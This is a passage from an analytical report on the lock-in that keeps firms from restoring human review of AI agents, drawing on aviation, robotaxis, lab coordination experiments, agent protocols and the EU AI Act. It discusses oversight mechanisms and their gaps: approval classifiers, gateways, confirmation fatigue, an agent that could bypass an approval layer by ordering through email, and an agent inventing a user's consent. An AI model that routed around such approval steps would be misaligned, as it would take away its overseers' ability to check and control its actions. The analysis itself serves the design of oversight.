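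Restoring the second pilot was physically simple because the aircraft still had a second seat and set of controls, but it was politically harder. The change affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Groups representing pilots and business aviation asked for a delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). By late October the FAA was open to allowing single-pilot flights again under a different kind of certificate. This would require extra training and perhaps changes to the aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). After 40 years, many people had an interest in flying without the second pilot and were organised enough to defend it.

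### Cars without a steering wheel

Most American robotaxis, or driverless taxis, still have manual controls, but Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, has built one without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal vehicle standards are designed for vehicles with a human driver, and require rear visibility, windscreen wipers and a brake pedal. Zoox's vehicle therefore needs special permission under these standards, while Waymo's current cars don't because they keep their manual controls.

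In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. It can charge for rides once it has state and local approval. NHTSA found the vehicle as safe as one that meets the waived standards, but its administrator told Reuters that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software worked. Zoox must file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems (Carrier Management, 2026).

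The exemption is temporary, but the government is also changing the rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). NHTSA is revising other standards and expects that companies may eventually need no individual exemptions.

Zoox employs remote assistants who monitor its vehicles and can help when one has difficulty. They do part of a driver's job, but they do not approve each turn or stop. If a child ran into the road, the car would have to brake before an assistant could respond.

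In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. When the company resumed automated driving in other cities the next year, it put people back behind the wheel, which it could do because its cars were adapted Chevrolets with manual controls. It could not have done this with the Origin, a van it had developed without them. General Motors shelved the Origin in 2024 and later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

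### Which obstacles apply to AI agents

Share trading became too fast for a person to approve each trade, and a car's emergency braking would be too. Many tasks that firms give to AI agents are slower. If a purchasing tender takes an hour or two, a person has time for a ten-minute check, unless the suppliers' quotes expire first.

Agents that work too fast for a person to approve each action can have automatic limits like those in trading, and these are easy to add in software. A purchasing agent could stop when its spending passed a threshold or when it sent the same order twice. But such limits catch only errors that look unusual. An agent that ordered the wrong grade of packaging, in a normal quantity and at a normal price, would not trigger any of them.

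Trading is the only one of the three industries in which other firms' choices made it costly to bring a person back. Ansett could keep its flight engineers and Cruise could restore its drivers regardless of what their competitors did, but an exchange that slowed down alone lost trades to the others. A manufacturer whose suppliers expect instant answers is in a similar position, but writing a common rule for thousands of unrelated suppliers would be harder than writing one for exchanges, which already had a common regulator.

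Lock-in from physical design applies least to AI agents. Adding an approval step to an agent doesn't require rebuilding hardware, and a company that runs its agents centrally can change them all at once. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox makes a similar point about its cars, which it owns and operates itself. But a firm may lack people who know how to review the work, just as the Citation's second seat would have been of little use without qualified pilots.

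Cost is often enough to explain why a human step is not restored, even without lock-in. It can also create opposition to restoring the step, as the Citation owners showed, because people who bought equipment or set their prices assuming nobody would review the work stand to lose if review returns.

A person's contribution is hardest to judge after the job has gone. Aviation regulators can still compare flights with one pilot and two, but they have no modern airliners flying with a flight engineer to compare with those flying without one. Firms using AI agents can keep such a comparison by having people review a sample of the work. The manufacturer with 3,000 orders a month could have people check a random 300 each month before they go out, which would take 50 hours instead of 500. If one order in a hundred contained a serious error, the reviewers would encounter about 36 such errors a year,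 and the firm would learn how many they caught. The reviews would also keep some staff in practice. A sample this small would probably miss a rare fault like Knight's, so the firm would still need automatic limits to guard against one.

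## Laboratory experiments on groups choosing between technologies

Economists cannot rerun the history of keyboards or railways to see what would have happened if people had chosen differently. In a laboratory, they can decide which of two technologies is better, pay people to choose between them, and repeat the experiment with new groups. The subjects usually pick a platform on a screen, and their earnings depend on who else picks it. None of these experiments involves AI agents, but they show how often people leave a worse technology when they would all gain by leaving it together.

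### A head start for the worse platform

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested whether a head start could keep a group on the worse of two platforms. Eighty subjects played in groups of four. Each contest lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was open during the first five. In each of the last ten periods, all four subjects chose between the two platforms simultaneously.

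Each group had two subjects of one type and two of another, like buyers and suppliers. A subject gained when subjects of the other type joined the same platform, and usually lost a little when the other subject of the same type did. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment in Norway and reprinted its payoffs in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014). The table shows one of the two sets of payoffs from a buyer's side, after subtracting each platform's fee. Suppliers' payoffs mirror these.

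| Who else is on the buyer's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier | 1 | 1 |
| One supplier and the other buyer | 4 | 2 |
| One supplier | 7 | 5 |
| Both suppliers and the other buyer | 9 | 7 |
| Both suppliers | 10 | 8 |

When all four buyers are on the worse platform, each earns 7. A buyer who leaves alone earns 1, but if all four leave, each earns 9. This meets the definition of lock-in, and the firms in the 200-firm illustration faced the same problem after discovering the harm.

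In all 60 contests, however, the group ended up on the better platform. HKUST (2010), a summary from Hossain's university, reports that this happened whether the worse platform charged the higher or the lower fee. When the better platform charged more, it reached 90% of the market in four periods. When the better platform opened first, a worse newcomer drew some subjects away for only two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that theorists had exaggerated the danger of lock-in to a worse technology. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, a blog post about the paper, suggested abandoning the theory, except perhaps for languages.

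One reason for the result is that subjects risked little by trying the better platform. A subject who moved alone lost 6 in that period and could go back in the next. If the other three followed one period later, the first mover would gain 2 in each of the nine remaining periods, for a net gain of 12 after the initial loss. Once all four had moved, they had no reason to switch again, because anyone who left would earn 1 instead of 9. A firm that renegotiates its supply contracts to restore human review cannot reverse the change as easily if no other firm follows.

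### When two platforms survive

The payoffs also allow a split, because if one buyer and one supplier are on each platform, those on the worse one earn 5 and would earn only 4 by moving alone. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, looked for such splits in groups of four or eight. They expected about half their markets to keep both platforms, but according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), nearly all settled on one. When one platform was better for everybody, that platform won.

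Both platforms survived only when each type of subject earned much more on a different platform. The experiments suggest that a hospital pharmacy and a freight broker would end up with the same agent design if an error cost the pharmacy only modestly more than it cost the broker.

Hossain and Morgan later explained the strong pull of the better platform in *When Do Markets Tip?*, using a model in which people think only a few steps ahead about each other. With the payoffs in the table, a buyer who assumes that each of the other subjects will choose by tossing a coin expects about 5.4 on the better platform and 3.9 on the worse one, and so tries the better one. In Heggedal and Helland's replication, 75% of subjects with these payoffs chose the better platform as soon as they could.

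### One changed payoff

Heggedal and Helland then changed one number in the table, so that a buyer who is alone with both suppliers on the worse platform earns 19 instead of 8.

In theory this should make no difference. A buyer who expected both suppliers to be on the worse platform would have joined them anyway, since they would earn only 1 otherwise. The payoff of 19 can't last either, because the two suppliers earn only 2 each while they share one buyer, and either could earn 7 by moving to the other buyer. The other buyer, who earns 1, could earn 7 by coming back. The better platform is still the best one for the group, and anyone who leaves it without the others still earns 1.

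In practice, the change sharply reduced coordination. Heggedal and Helland used 108 subjects and made a similar change to the second set of payoffs. In the last of three contests, subjects with the original payoffs chose the better platform 97% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the changed payoffs. All four members of a group were on the better platform in 88% of periods with the original payoffs and 6% with the changed ones.

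Part of the reason is that the new payoff raises what the coin-tossing buyer can expect on the worse platform from 3.9 to about 5.3, nearly as much as on the better one. Some subjects therefore try the worse platform, and occasionally one of them earns 19. Heggedal and Helland found that subjects tended to repeat choices that had paid well, even though the conditions that made them pay had usually gone. Hossain, Minor and Morgan had seen something similar in one of their treatments, where the better platform attracted only 50 to 60% of subjects.

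AI agents could produce such a payoff. If one buyer restores human review, a rival that keeps its unreviewed agents may for a while be the only customer that accepts quotes instantly, and so get the best prices. Other firms might pursue that profit instead of joining a collective return to review, even if the profit would disappear once several of them did so.

However, the Norwegian groups were not locked in. They failed because they could not settle on either platform. With the changed payoffs, 27% of subjects switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4% with the original payoffs, and groups almost never settled on the worse platform. If switching were expensive, such groups might stop while still on the worse platform, but the experiment cannot show this because switching was free.

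*Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (Heggedal and Helland, 2012), an early version of the paper, reported only the replication and the effect of the changed payoff. The published version adds that a head start did matter. When the worse platform had opened first, subjects were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the changed payoffs and 9 points less likely under the original ones, although the second estimate is less certain. This effect is much weaker than lock-in, but the head start lasted only five periods.

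### The cost of going first

In *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects* (2012), Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey studied the risk of choosing a technology that others may not choose. They define a technology's critical mass as the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for everyone else. Subjects in their experiment were drawn to the technology that paid more if all of them chose it, but also to the less risky one, which had the lower critical mass. They note that a technology's value to someone who uses it alone is another guide to its risk.

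In the 200-firm illustration, an assurance-first firm that restored review on its own would lose 12, and about 60 firms would have to restore review before the other assurance-first firms wanted to follow. If users of both designs shared half of the gains from adoption, a firm acting alone would lose only 2, and 20 firms would be enough. In both cases the firms would get the same payoff if they all returned to review together.

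Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, varied the loss from moving alone while keeping the joint payoff fixed. They tested Farrell and Saloner's model on pairs of subjects who both started on an old platform. Each subject drew a private value *v* between 0 and 10 for the new platform. A subject could switch at once, which was irreversible, or wait to see what the other did and then decide. The payoffs were:

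| Outcome | Subject's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stay | 7 |
| Both switch | *v* + 2 |
| Only the other switches | 5 |
| Only the subject switches | *v* in one version, *v*/2 in the other |

A subject who draws 8 can switch safely in the first version, because switching pays 8 even if the other subject stays. In the second version, switching pays 4 if the other stays and 10 if the other follows. The model predicts that the other subject will follow if their value is above 3, which has a 70% chance, so switching first is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average. Waiting is worth about 7.8, so the subject should switch first in both versions.

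Among subjects with values above 7, 92% switched first when it was safe and 71% did when it was risky. Those facing the risk earned less on average than they could have because they were so cautious. Subjects had much less trouble following. Those whom the model expected to wait and follow did so about 90% of the time once the other player had switched, and they nearly always stayed if the other player had stayed.

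For AI agents, then, the relevant figure is how much a firm would lose by restoring review when its trading partners do not. A manufacturer could estimate this by having people approve some of its orders for a month and counting the quotes that expire before approval. If few expire, the laboratory experiment suggests that the manufacturer may be willing to restore review first and that others may follow. If most expire, it will probably wait, even if it believes its partners also want review back.

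Letting subjects state a preference before they chose also helped. Among pairs who wanted the same platform, earnings rose from 89% to 95% of the maximum, although this comes from one session with 20 students. Trade associations could similarly let firms state a preference for longer quotation periods.

One possible remedy is to compensate firms that go first and are not followed. Heggedal and colleagues did not test this insurance on subjects, but they calculated that in their model each unit of money spent on it would raise total payoffs by less than one unit. That estimate may be too low for a large market, because a leader in a pair can bring along only one other user, whereas in the 200-firm illustration the first 60 firms brought along all the rest.

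### Compatibility and switching costs

In most of these experiments, subjects face fixed payoffs and no vendor tries to win them over. Chakravarty's *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) added an owner who could set a price, as in Katz and Shapiro's model. Buyers behaved much as the model predicts, but support for the model as a whole was mixed.

In *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities*, Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak (2013) tested two policies that might weaken lock-in. They divided 180 subjects into groups of two sellers and seven buyers. In each round a buyer received 5 for making a purchase and 3 for every buyer in the same network, minus the price. A buyer who left the other six for a rival seller gave up 18 in network benefits if the products were incompatible and nothing if they were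 compatible. In some rounds the rules made the products compatible, and in others they were compatible only if both sellers agreed. Changing sellers was free in half the rounds and cost 5 in the rest.

| | Switching is free | Switching costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyers who changed seller** | | |
| Sellers decide on compatibility | 45% | 25% |
| Compulsory compatibility | 41% | 17% |
| **Average earnings per buyer** | | |
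| Sellers decide on compatibility | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Compulsory compatibility | 21.2 | 19.0 |

Both policies made buyers better off, though neither lowered prices. When switching was free, about 87% of buyers bought the cheaper product, compared with about 61% when it cost 5. Compulsory compatibility raised buyers' earnings because they benefited from the whole market wherever they bought, but it did not make them switch more.

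The two products in this experiment were equally good, so price was the only reason to switch. A converter could do more to help firms switch to human review if they already wanted it and only the loss of trading partners was stopping them.

When compatibility was optional, the two sellers agreed on it in only 43% of rounds. Sellers with many customers were less willing to agree when switching was expensive, because incompatibility then protected their position. This fits Farrell and Saloner's finding that a sole supplier may gain from making conversion costly.

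A fixed cost can also stop a group from adopting something better. In Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang's *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (2017), buyers and merchants could switch to a new payment method that was best for the group as a whole, but merchants had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. When the fee was low, everyone soon adopted the new method. When the fee was high enough, merchants gradually learned to refuse the new method, and the group stayed with the old one. None of Hossain and Morgan's 60 contests ended this way. Restoring human review also has fixed costs, and a firm may decide they are not worth paying if it expects few partners to accept slower orders.

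### What the laboratory leaves out

Heggedal and Helland's sessions lasted 75 minutes on average, which is too short for participants to forget how to use the other platform or for outside companies to build tools for the one in use. Kopczewski and colleagues charged buyers 5 to switch sellers, whether they had stayed for one round or ten. A firm's cost of restoring human review is likely to rise over time, so these experiments probably make leaving look easier than it would be for a firm.

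Subjects could also see from their payoffs which platform was better if everyone used it, whereas firms may disagree about whether review is worth having. Kopczewski and colleagues describe an internet experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider in which 20 people, each with a private and imperfect clue about which of two options was better, chose between them in turn. When subjects earned more by matching the others, the most common outcome (six of 12 cases) was that everyone chose the option that had looked better at the start, ignoring both their own clue and earlier choices. Firms that each notice a few bad orders might likewise keep their unreviewed agents because each expects the others to do so. Firms may also be less ready to follow one another than subjects were. Heggedal and colleagues point to an experiment by Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman in which subjects were unsure about underlying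 conditions rather than about each other's preferences, and one subject's move had much less influence on the other.

In these experiments, "better" means better for the people choosing, and their choices don't affect anyone outside the laboratory. If unreviewed agents save firms money but harm patients or small suppliers, Hossain and Morgan's result would suggest that firms that coordinate well will quickly abandon human review despite the harm.

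The groups are also very small. In a group of four, one person who switches is a quarter of the market and the other three notice at once, whereas one firm among 200 is half a percent. If each of the 100 assurance-first firms in the illustration independently had a 50% chance of restoring review, the probability that at least 60 would do so is about 3%. With a 70% chance each, it is about 99%. In a large market, a modest change in confidence could therefore decide whether review returns.

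Outside the laboratory, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* studied TikTok users and compared a ban that would remove everyone from the app with one person's decision to leave it. The value of alternative apps to users rose more under the ban than when one person left alone. Similarly, asking each firm what it would pay to restore human review on its own could underestimate what review would be worth if its trading partners restored it too.

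## What agent protocols and tools build in

When a firm restores human review, it loses only the gains from adoption that depend on agents working without review. How much it loses depends partly on protocols, the technical standards agents use to reach tools, deal with other agents and make payments. The current versions of three important protocols all let a request wait for a person. The firms that use the protocols set most of the deadlines that make waiting a disadvantage.

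The specifications use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that developers can set aside for good reason, and "may" for options.

### Connecting an agent to its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools such as databases and ordering systems. The agent runs in an application called the client, and a server provides the tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes, the client first requests a list of tools from the server. The AI model chooses one, and the client sends the server the tool's name and inputs such as a product and a quantity. The server runs the tool and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model.

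A request can wait for a person at two points. The client can ask its user before sending anything, so the delay places no load on the server. Alternatively, the server can reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation. The client then asks its user and resends the request with the answer.

MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool request and that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Developers may choose how users interact with tools, so a client that never asks for approval still complies with the protocol. A server that asks for confirmation receives only an answer, which could have come from a program instead of a person.

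Until July 2026, servers that asked for confirmation were hard to run on a large scale. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, explains that developers commonly kept a connection open while the person decided, and held the half-finished request in one server's memory. The connection could time out, or a routine restart could erase the request. Under the version released on 28 July, the server ends its reply and gives the client a record of the request's progress. The client returns this record with the person's answer, and any copy of the server can continue from there.

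In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent asks to run a script that deletes data from a company database. The server requires confirmation and rejects any answer that arrives after more than five minutes. Caldeira chose that limit, and another developer could allow a day.

The old arrangement put agents with human review at a disadvantage, probably unintentionally, and a software release removed much of that disadvantage. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase says its tools can now check with users before creating a paid project or deleting data.

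For longer waits, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension that works only if both the client and the server support it. The server gives the client a task ID, which the client uses to check for progress or to send a person's answer. The server can keep a task indefinitely or set an expiry time, after which it may delete the task.

Waiting also creates a risk of duplicate orders. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* notes that resuming a request means sending it again, and cites US National Security Agency guidance that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not itself guard against an action running twice. An ordering system therefore has to recognise repeated requests. Unreviewed agents need the same protection, because MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires a client to resend its request if its connection breaks.

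### Delegating work to another firm's agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another without seeing how the other operates. Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. An agent that receives a message can answer at once or open a task and report its state. The states in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* include "working", "completed" and "rejected". Two others mark tasks that are interrupted because the agent needs more input or proof of identity.

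A2A is designed for tasks that may take a long time and involve people. If a supplier's agent needs the buyer to confirm something, it marks the task "input required". The buyer's agent can then ask a person and continue the task later by sending a message with the same task ID. If the supplier is slow, the buyer's agent can check the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or provide an address where the supplier's agent can send a notification.

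Human approval is optional in A2A. If an agent does ask a person, the protocol does not require the other side to keep its offer open while that person decides. Agents may also discard old conversations under their own policies.

When one agent sends another a request, the call by default stays open until the task ends or the other agent needs something. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, considers this sensible for a five-second answer but not for a twenty-minute job, and suspects this default when calls time out. A call could also time out while a supplier's manager takes twenty minutes to approve a discount. Developers can prevent this by changing one setting, and they have a reason to do so even if no person is involved, because some agents work on a task for hours. Software that can wait for a slow agent can also wait for a slow approver, so improvements of this kind are shared returns.

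### Payments with and without a person present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which also began at Google, uses digitally signed permissions called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy.

The direct mode requires human review. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout with the final items and price, and the agent passes it to a trusted screen, where the user reviews and approves the purchase. No language model may run this screen, which makes it harder for an agent to invent the user's consent. The merchant and the payment provider must verify the resulting mandates before the sale goes through.

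In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance, and the agent later signs a purchase within them. Merchants and payment providers must check that the purchase respects the limits. The permission should expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent must not use it for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. These rules restrict the agent, but no human reviews the purchase before it takes effect.

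Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. A buyer who had to approve the final price would often miss them, so only low-oversight agents offer this gain. Both modes use most of the rest of AP2. Merchants receive the same kind of final mandate in each, and the main difference is whose signature they check. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the industry body that now oversees AP2, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent, which is useful in a dispute in either mode.

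AP2 leaves the checkout process to other commerce protocols, so a merchant may still withdraw a price before the user has approved it. A buyer who wants to approve purchases can often use an ordinary online checkout instead of AP2.

### Governance and adoption

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. A2A joined on 17 August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). A few days earlier, the foundation had 247 member organisations, including Visa and Wells Fargo (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure login, in a move announced on 28 April (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026).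 Two FIDO working groups will develop the specification further, according to AP2's website.

Adoption has been quick. MCP's main software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported in April, a year after A2A's launch, that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol. Neither figure shows how many agents work without review, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly and an organisation can support A2A while a person approves everything its agents do. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, gives a more concrete usage figure, reporting that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

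Shared governance makes firms less dependent on one vendor. It also gives them a forum for organising joint changes, as the railway cartel did for the American South. MCP's July release was incompatible with older versions in several respects, and its maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. Members could use the same process to add a standard way for buyers to request a longer quote, but the foundation could not make suppliers grant one.

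### Permission settings in coding agents

A vendor can move many users from one design to another by changing a default, even if the protocols stay the same. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it takes certain actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that users had to turn on. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) takes over from the user in checking each tool request. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

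Auto mode later became the default on four subscription plans, including the Team plan for businesses. Anthropic left it optional for large organisations and cloud customers to give administrators time to review the change, but planned to extend the default to them within about a month (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on the four plans for the classifier's computing, which made automatic approval cheaper relative to human review.

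Organisations can overrule the default because administrators' settings take priority over developers' own, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Administrators can disable auto mode and a more permissive mode that skips approval prompts and that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. They can also add what Anthropic calls a human checkpoint, which requires a person's approval for selected actions, such as sending code to a shared repository, and leaves the rest to the classifier. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode.

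OpenAI's Codex, at least in its late 2025 versions, relied on a fixed boundary instead of a classifier. By default it could edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needed approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. Users could set it to ask more often or not at all, and an organisation could centrally forbid the most permissive settings. A fixed boundary is easier to predict than a classifier's decisions, but it does not stop a harmful change inside the project folder.

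Both products support both designs, so an administrator could restore approval in an afternoon. The software itself is therefore unlikely to cause lock-in. But a team that never changes the default may plan its work and staffing around an agent that rarely stops to ask for approval.

### One purchase, without and with approval

The manufacturer that buys packaging through unreviewed agents shows what would have to change. Suppose it runs short of cartons at 2 p.m. Its purchasing agent reads the stock level through MCP and uses A2A to ask three suppliers' agents for 20,000 cartons by Thursday. One supplier's agent reserves the cartons, gets a price from a haulier and offers to deliver them for $9,000. The offer is valid for ten minutes.

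A manufacturer's agent compares three offers and accepts one. It signs the payment under a mandate with a $10,000 limit, which a manager approved that morning. The supplier's software checks the mandate, confirms the order and books a truck. By 2.03 p.m. both firms have a record of the sale, and no one at either firm has looked at it.

With human approval, the purchasing agent stops after it has chosen an offer. It sends a buyer the three offers and the stock level. The buyer is in a meeting, opens the request at 2.50 p.m., checks it for ten minutes and approves it at 3 p.m. By then the ten-minute offer has expired. For the purchase to work, the two firms and the haulier have to make these changes:

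| Component | Change | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Stop before accepting, save its progress and resume later | Manufacturer |
| Ordering tool | Refuse an acceptance without approval, and ignore repeats | Manufacturer |
| Approval screen | Show the offers and the reason for the order | Manufacturer |
| Staff | Appoint and train an approver and a deputy | Manufacturer |
| Order records | Add who approved the order and when | Manufacturer |
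| Payment | Have the approver sign the final checkout | Manufacturer and payment provider |
| Supplier's agent | Keep the task open while the approver decides | Supplier |
| Price | Extend the offer from ten minutes to two hours | Supplier |
| Stock | Reserve the cartons for the same time | Supplier |
| Delivery | Hold the price and the place on the truck | Haulier |
| Contract | Allow more time to confirm an offer | Manufacturer and supplier |

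A manufacturer that restores human review can keep the AI model, the connection to the stock system, the agents' cards and the checks on each firm's identity unchanged. These components produce the shared returns, and they probably account for most of what the firms spent on technology. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that before A2A, engineers had to write new code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks. The manufacturer still avoids that work after it restores review.

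The design-specific returns are in the deadlines, prices and staffing. The supplier can offer a low price partly because it reserves stock only briefly. If it makes 60 offers an hour and each reserves $9,000 of cartons for the full ten minutes, it has ten offers open at a time and $90,000 of stock reserved. If every offer lasted two hours, it would have 120 open and $1.08 million reserved.

Giving longer offers to a single cautious customer would cost the supplier much less. If only 5% of the offers lasted two hours, the reserved stock would rise from $90,000 to about $140,000, so the supplier might sell longer offers for a small premium. At a 1% premium, the manufacturer would pay $90 more for the cartons and could restore human review without anyone else's cooperation. Lock-in becomes more likely if the supplier has built its pricing software around instant acceptance and sees too little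 demand to add longer offers. The manufacturer then depends on other buyers to ask for them too.

In the 200-firm illustration, assurance-first firms could restore review on their own if less than 40% of the gains from adoption were design-specific. The protocols alone would probably keep the design-specific share well below 40%. But the share could be higher for a firm in a trade where the best prices go to whoever accepts first, even though it uses the same protocols.

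### Approval in a separate layer

The manufacturer may not have to rebuild its purchasing agent to add human review. Software between the agent and its tools can hold selected requests until a person approves them. This software acts as a converter between an agent built to work without review and a firm that wants review. Agno, which makes software for building agents, offers such a control as a setting. Developers can turn it on without changing any code, according to the company's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026).

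A firm can also put the control in a gateway, a program that all its agents' requests pass through. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have had to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can recognise a request to accept an offer without reading the rest of the message. A tool's developers can have an order's value copied into a header as well, so that the gateway can hold only orders above, say, $5,000 for approval. The firm should make its own list of tools that need approval, because MCP forbids clients to trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trustworthy server.

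This is good evidence against lock-in inside a firm. The first two rows of the table become a matter of configuration, and vendors can supply a standard approval screen. But the layer has to work reliably. Agno was announcing a fix to a setting that should have applied to MCP tools but had not. An agent that can also place orders by email or through a website could bypass the layer.

An approval layer can also produce more requests than people can consider. Ou (2026) argues in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* that approval of each tool request is solved in theory but not in practice, because people tire of confirming. If each of the manufacturer's 3,000 monthly orders involved 15 tool requests, people would have to make 45,000 decisions a month. Only the acceptance commits the firm, so the layer could hold only that request for approval, reducing the number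 to 3,000. A spending threshold that caught one order in ten would reduce it to 300.

The greater limitation is that a layer on the buyer's side does not make the supplier's offer last longer. The manufacturer might be able to use such a layer to restore human review on its own if most offers lasted several hours, but not if most expired in ten minutes.

The agent could instead accept the offer at once, subject to a person's right to cancel within two hours. This would count as human review if the supplier did nothing irreversible during that time. Current protocols do not guarantee this right. Under MCP's extension for long tasks, a server must acknowledge a cancellation request but need not stop working, and A2A does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The manufacturer would need the right in its contract, and the supplier's systems would have to implement it.

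### Switching costs when code is cheap

Where a firm still has to change its software, AI coding agents reduce the work involved. Airbnb reported in 2025 that AI models had helped it convert almost 3,500 test files to a different software library in six weeks, a job it had estimated would take a year and a half of engineering time by hand. The saving is based on Airbnb's own estimate, and the task was unusually well suited to AI because software could check much of the result and no other firm had to agree to the change.

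Measured migration costs for agent systems are harder to find. Model Context Protocol's maintainers expected "some migration cost" from its July release, especially for developers whose software depended on the old sessions, but gave no figure. Developers can avoid part of that cost because the old and new versions can run side by side. The documentation for the protocol's new TypeScript kit describes a server that handles both at the same address. A2A servers can likewise offer versions 0.3 and 1.0 together, although Agentic AI Foundation's list of the differences shows that version 1.0 renamed many of the commands and task states.

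Frequent changes like these may make it easier to restore review. A firm that already has to update its connections can add an approval step at the same time, with little extra work beyond the step itself.

Cheaper code can also make a joint return worthwhile. In the earlier example of ten firms, returning together would cost 16 million dollars and bring in only 15 million. If software accounts for 4 million of that cost and coding agents make it 90% cheaper, the total falls to 12.4 million and the firms gain 2.6 million.

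The other 12 million remains, mostly to pay for things that coding agents cannot supply. Schieferdecker argues that as machines write more of the code, engineers' work shifts towards stating precisely what a system should do and verifying that it does. To restore review, the manufacturer would have to decide which orders need approval, what an approver must see and who is responsible for a late order. It would also have to check that no order could avoid the new step. Its approvers would still need to know enough about packaging and freight to spot a bad order, and its suppliers would have to agree to new deadlines.

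Free software would not remove an obstacle that comes from trading partners' behaviour, and cheap code may even strengthen it. A small supplier that could never afford to build an agent can now have one that answers instantly, and each supplier that gets one gives buyers another reason to accept without waiting for a person.

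## Laws and formal standards that require human oversight

If the law required people to review some of what agents do, the firms it covered would have to keep buying agents that allow for review, and vendors of low-oversight agents could not win them over. Vendors would keep improving approval screens for these firms, and suppliers who wanted their business would keep offering quotes that last long enough for a person to decide. People would also keep training as approvers. A firm outside the law that had given up human review and later wanted it back could buy the same products, hire the same people and ask for the same terms.

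Suppose a law makes 20 of the assurance-first firms in the 200-firm illustration restore review after the firms discover the harm. The next assurance-first firm to restore it would then lose 8 instead of 12, and the rest would follow after about 40 voluntary moves instead of 60. But the 20 firms would each be 10 worse off until others joined them, because they would have few compatible partners.

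The benefit may stay within one trade. A freight broker, for example, gains little if only hospital pharmacy suppliers offer slow quotes. The law also creates demand only for the kind of oversight it requires, so if it requires only a stop button, vendors have no guaranteed market for approval screens.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but it does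 not stop the manufacturer from running its purchasing agent without any oversight, because an agent that buys cartons would not be high-risk.

Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider chooses measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. It must enable the overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The table applies these five things to an agent that screens applicants for a hospital.

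| What the overseer must be able to do | Example | Does the action wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
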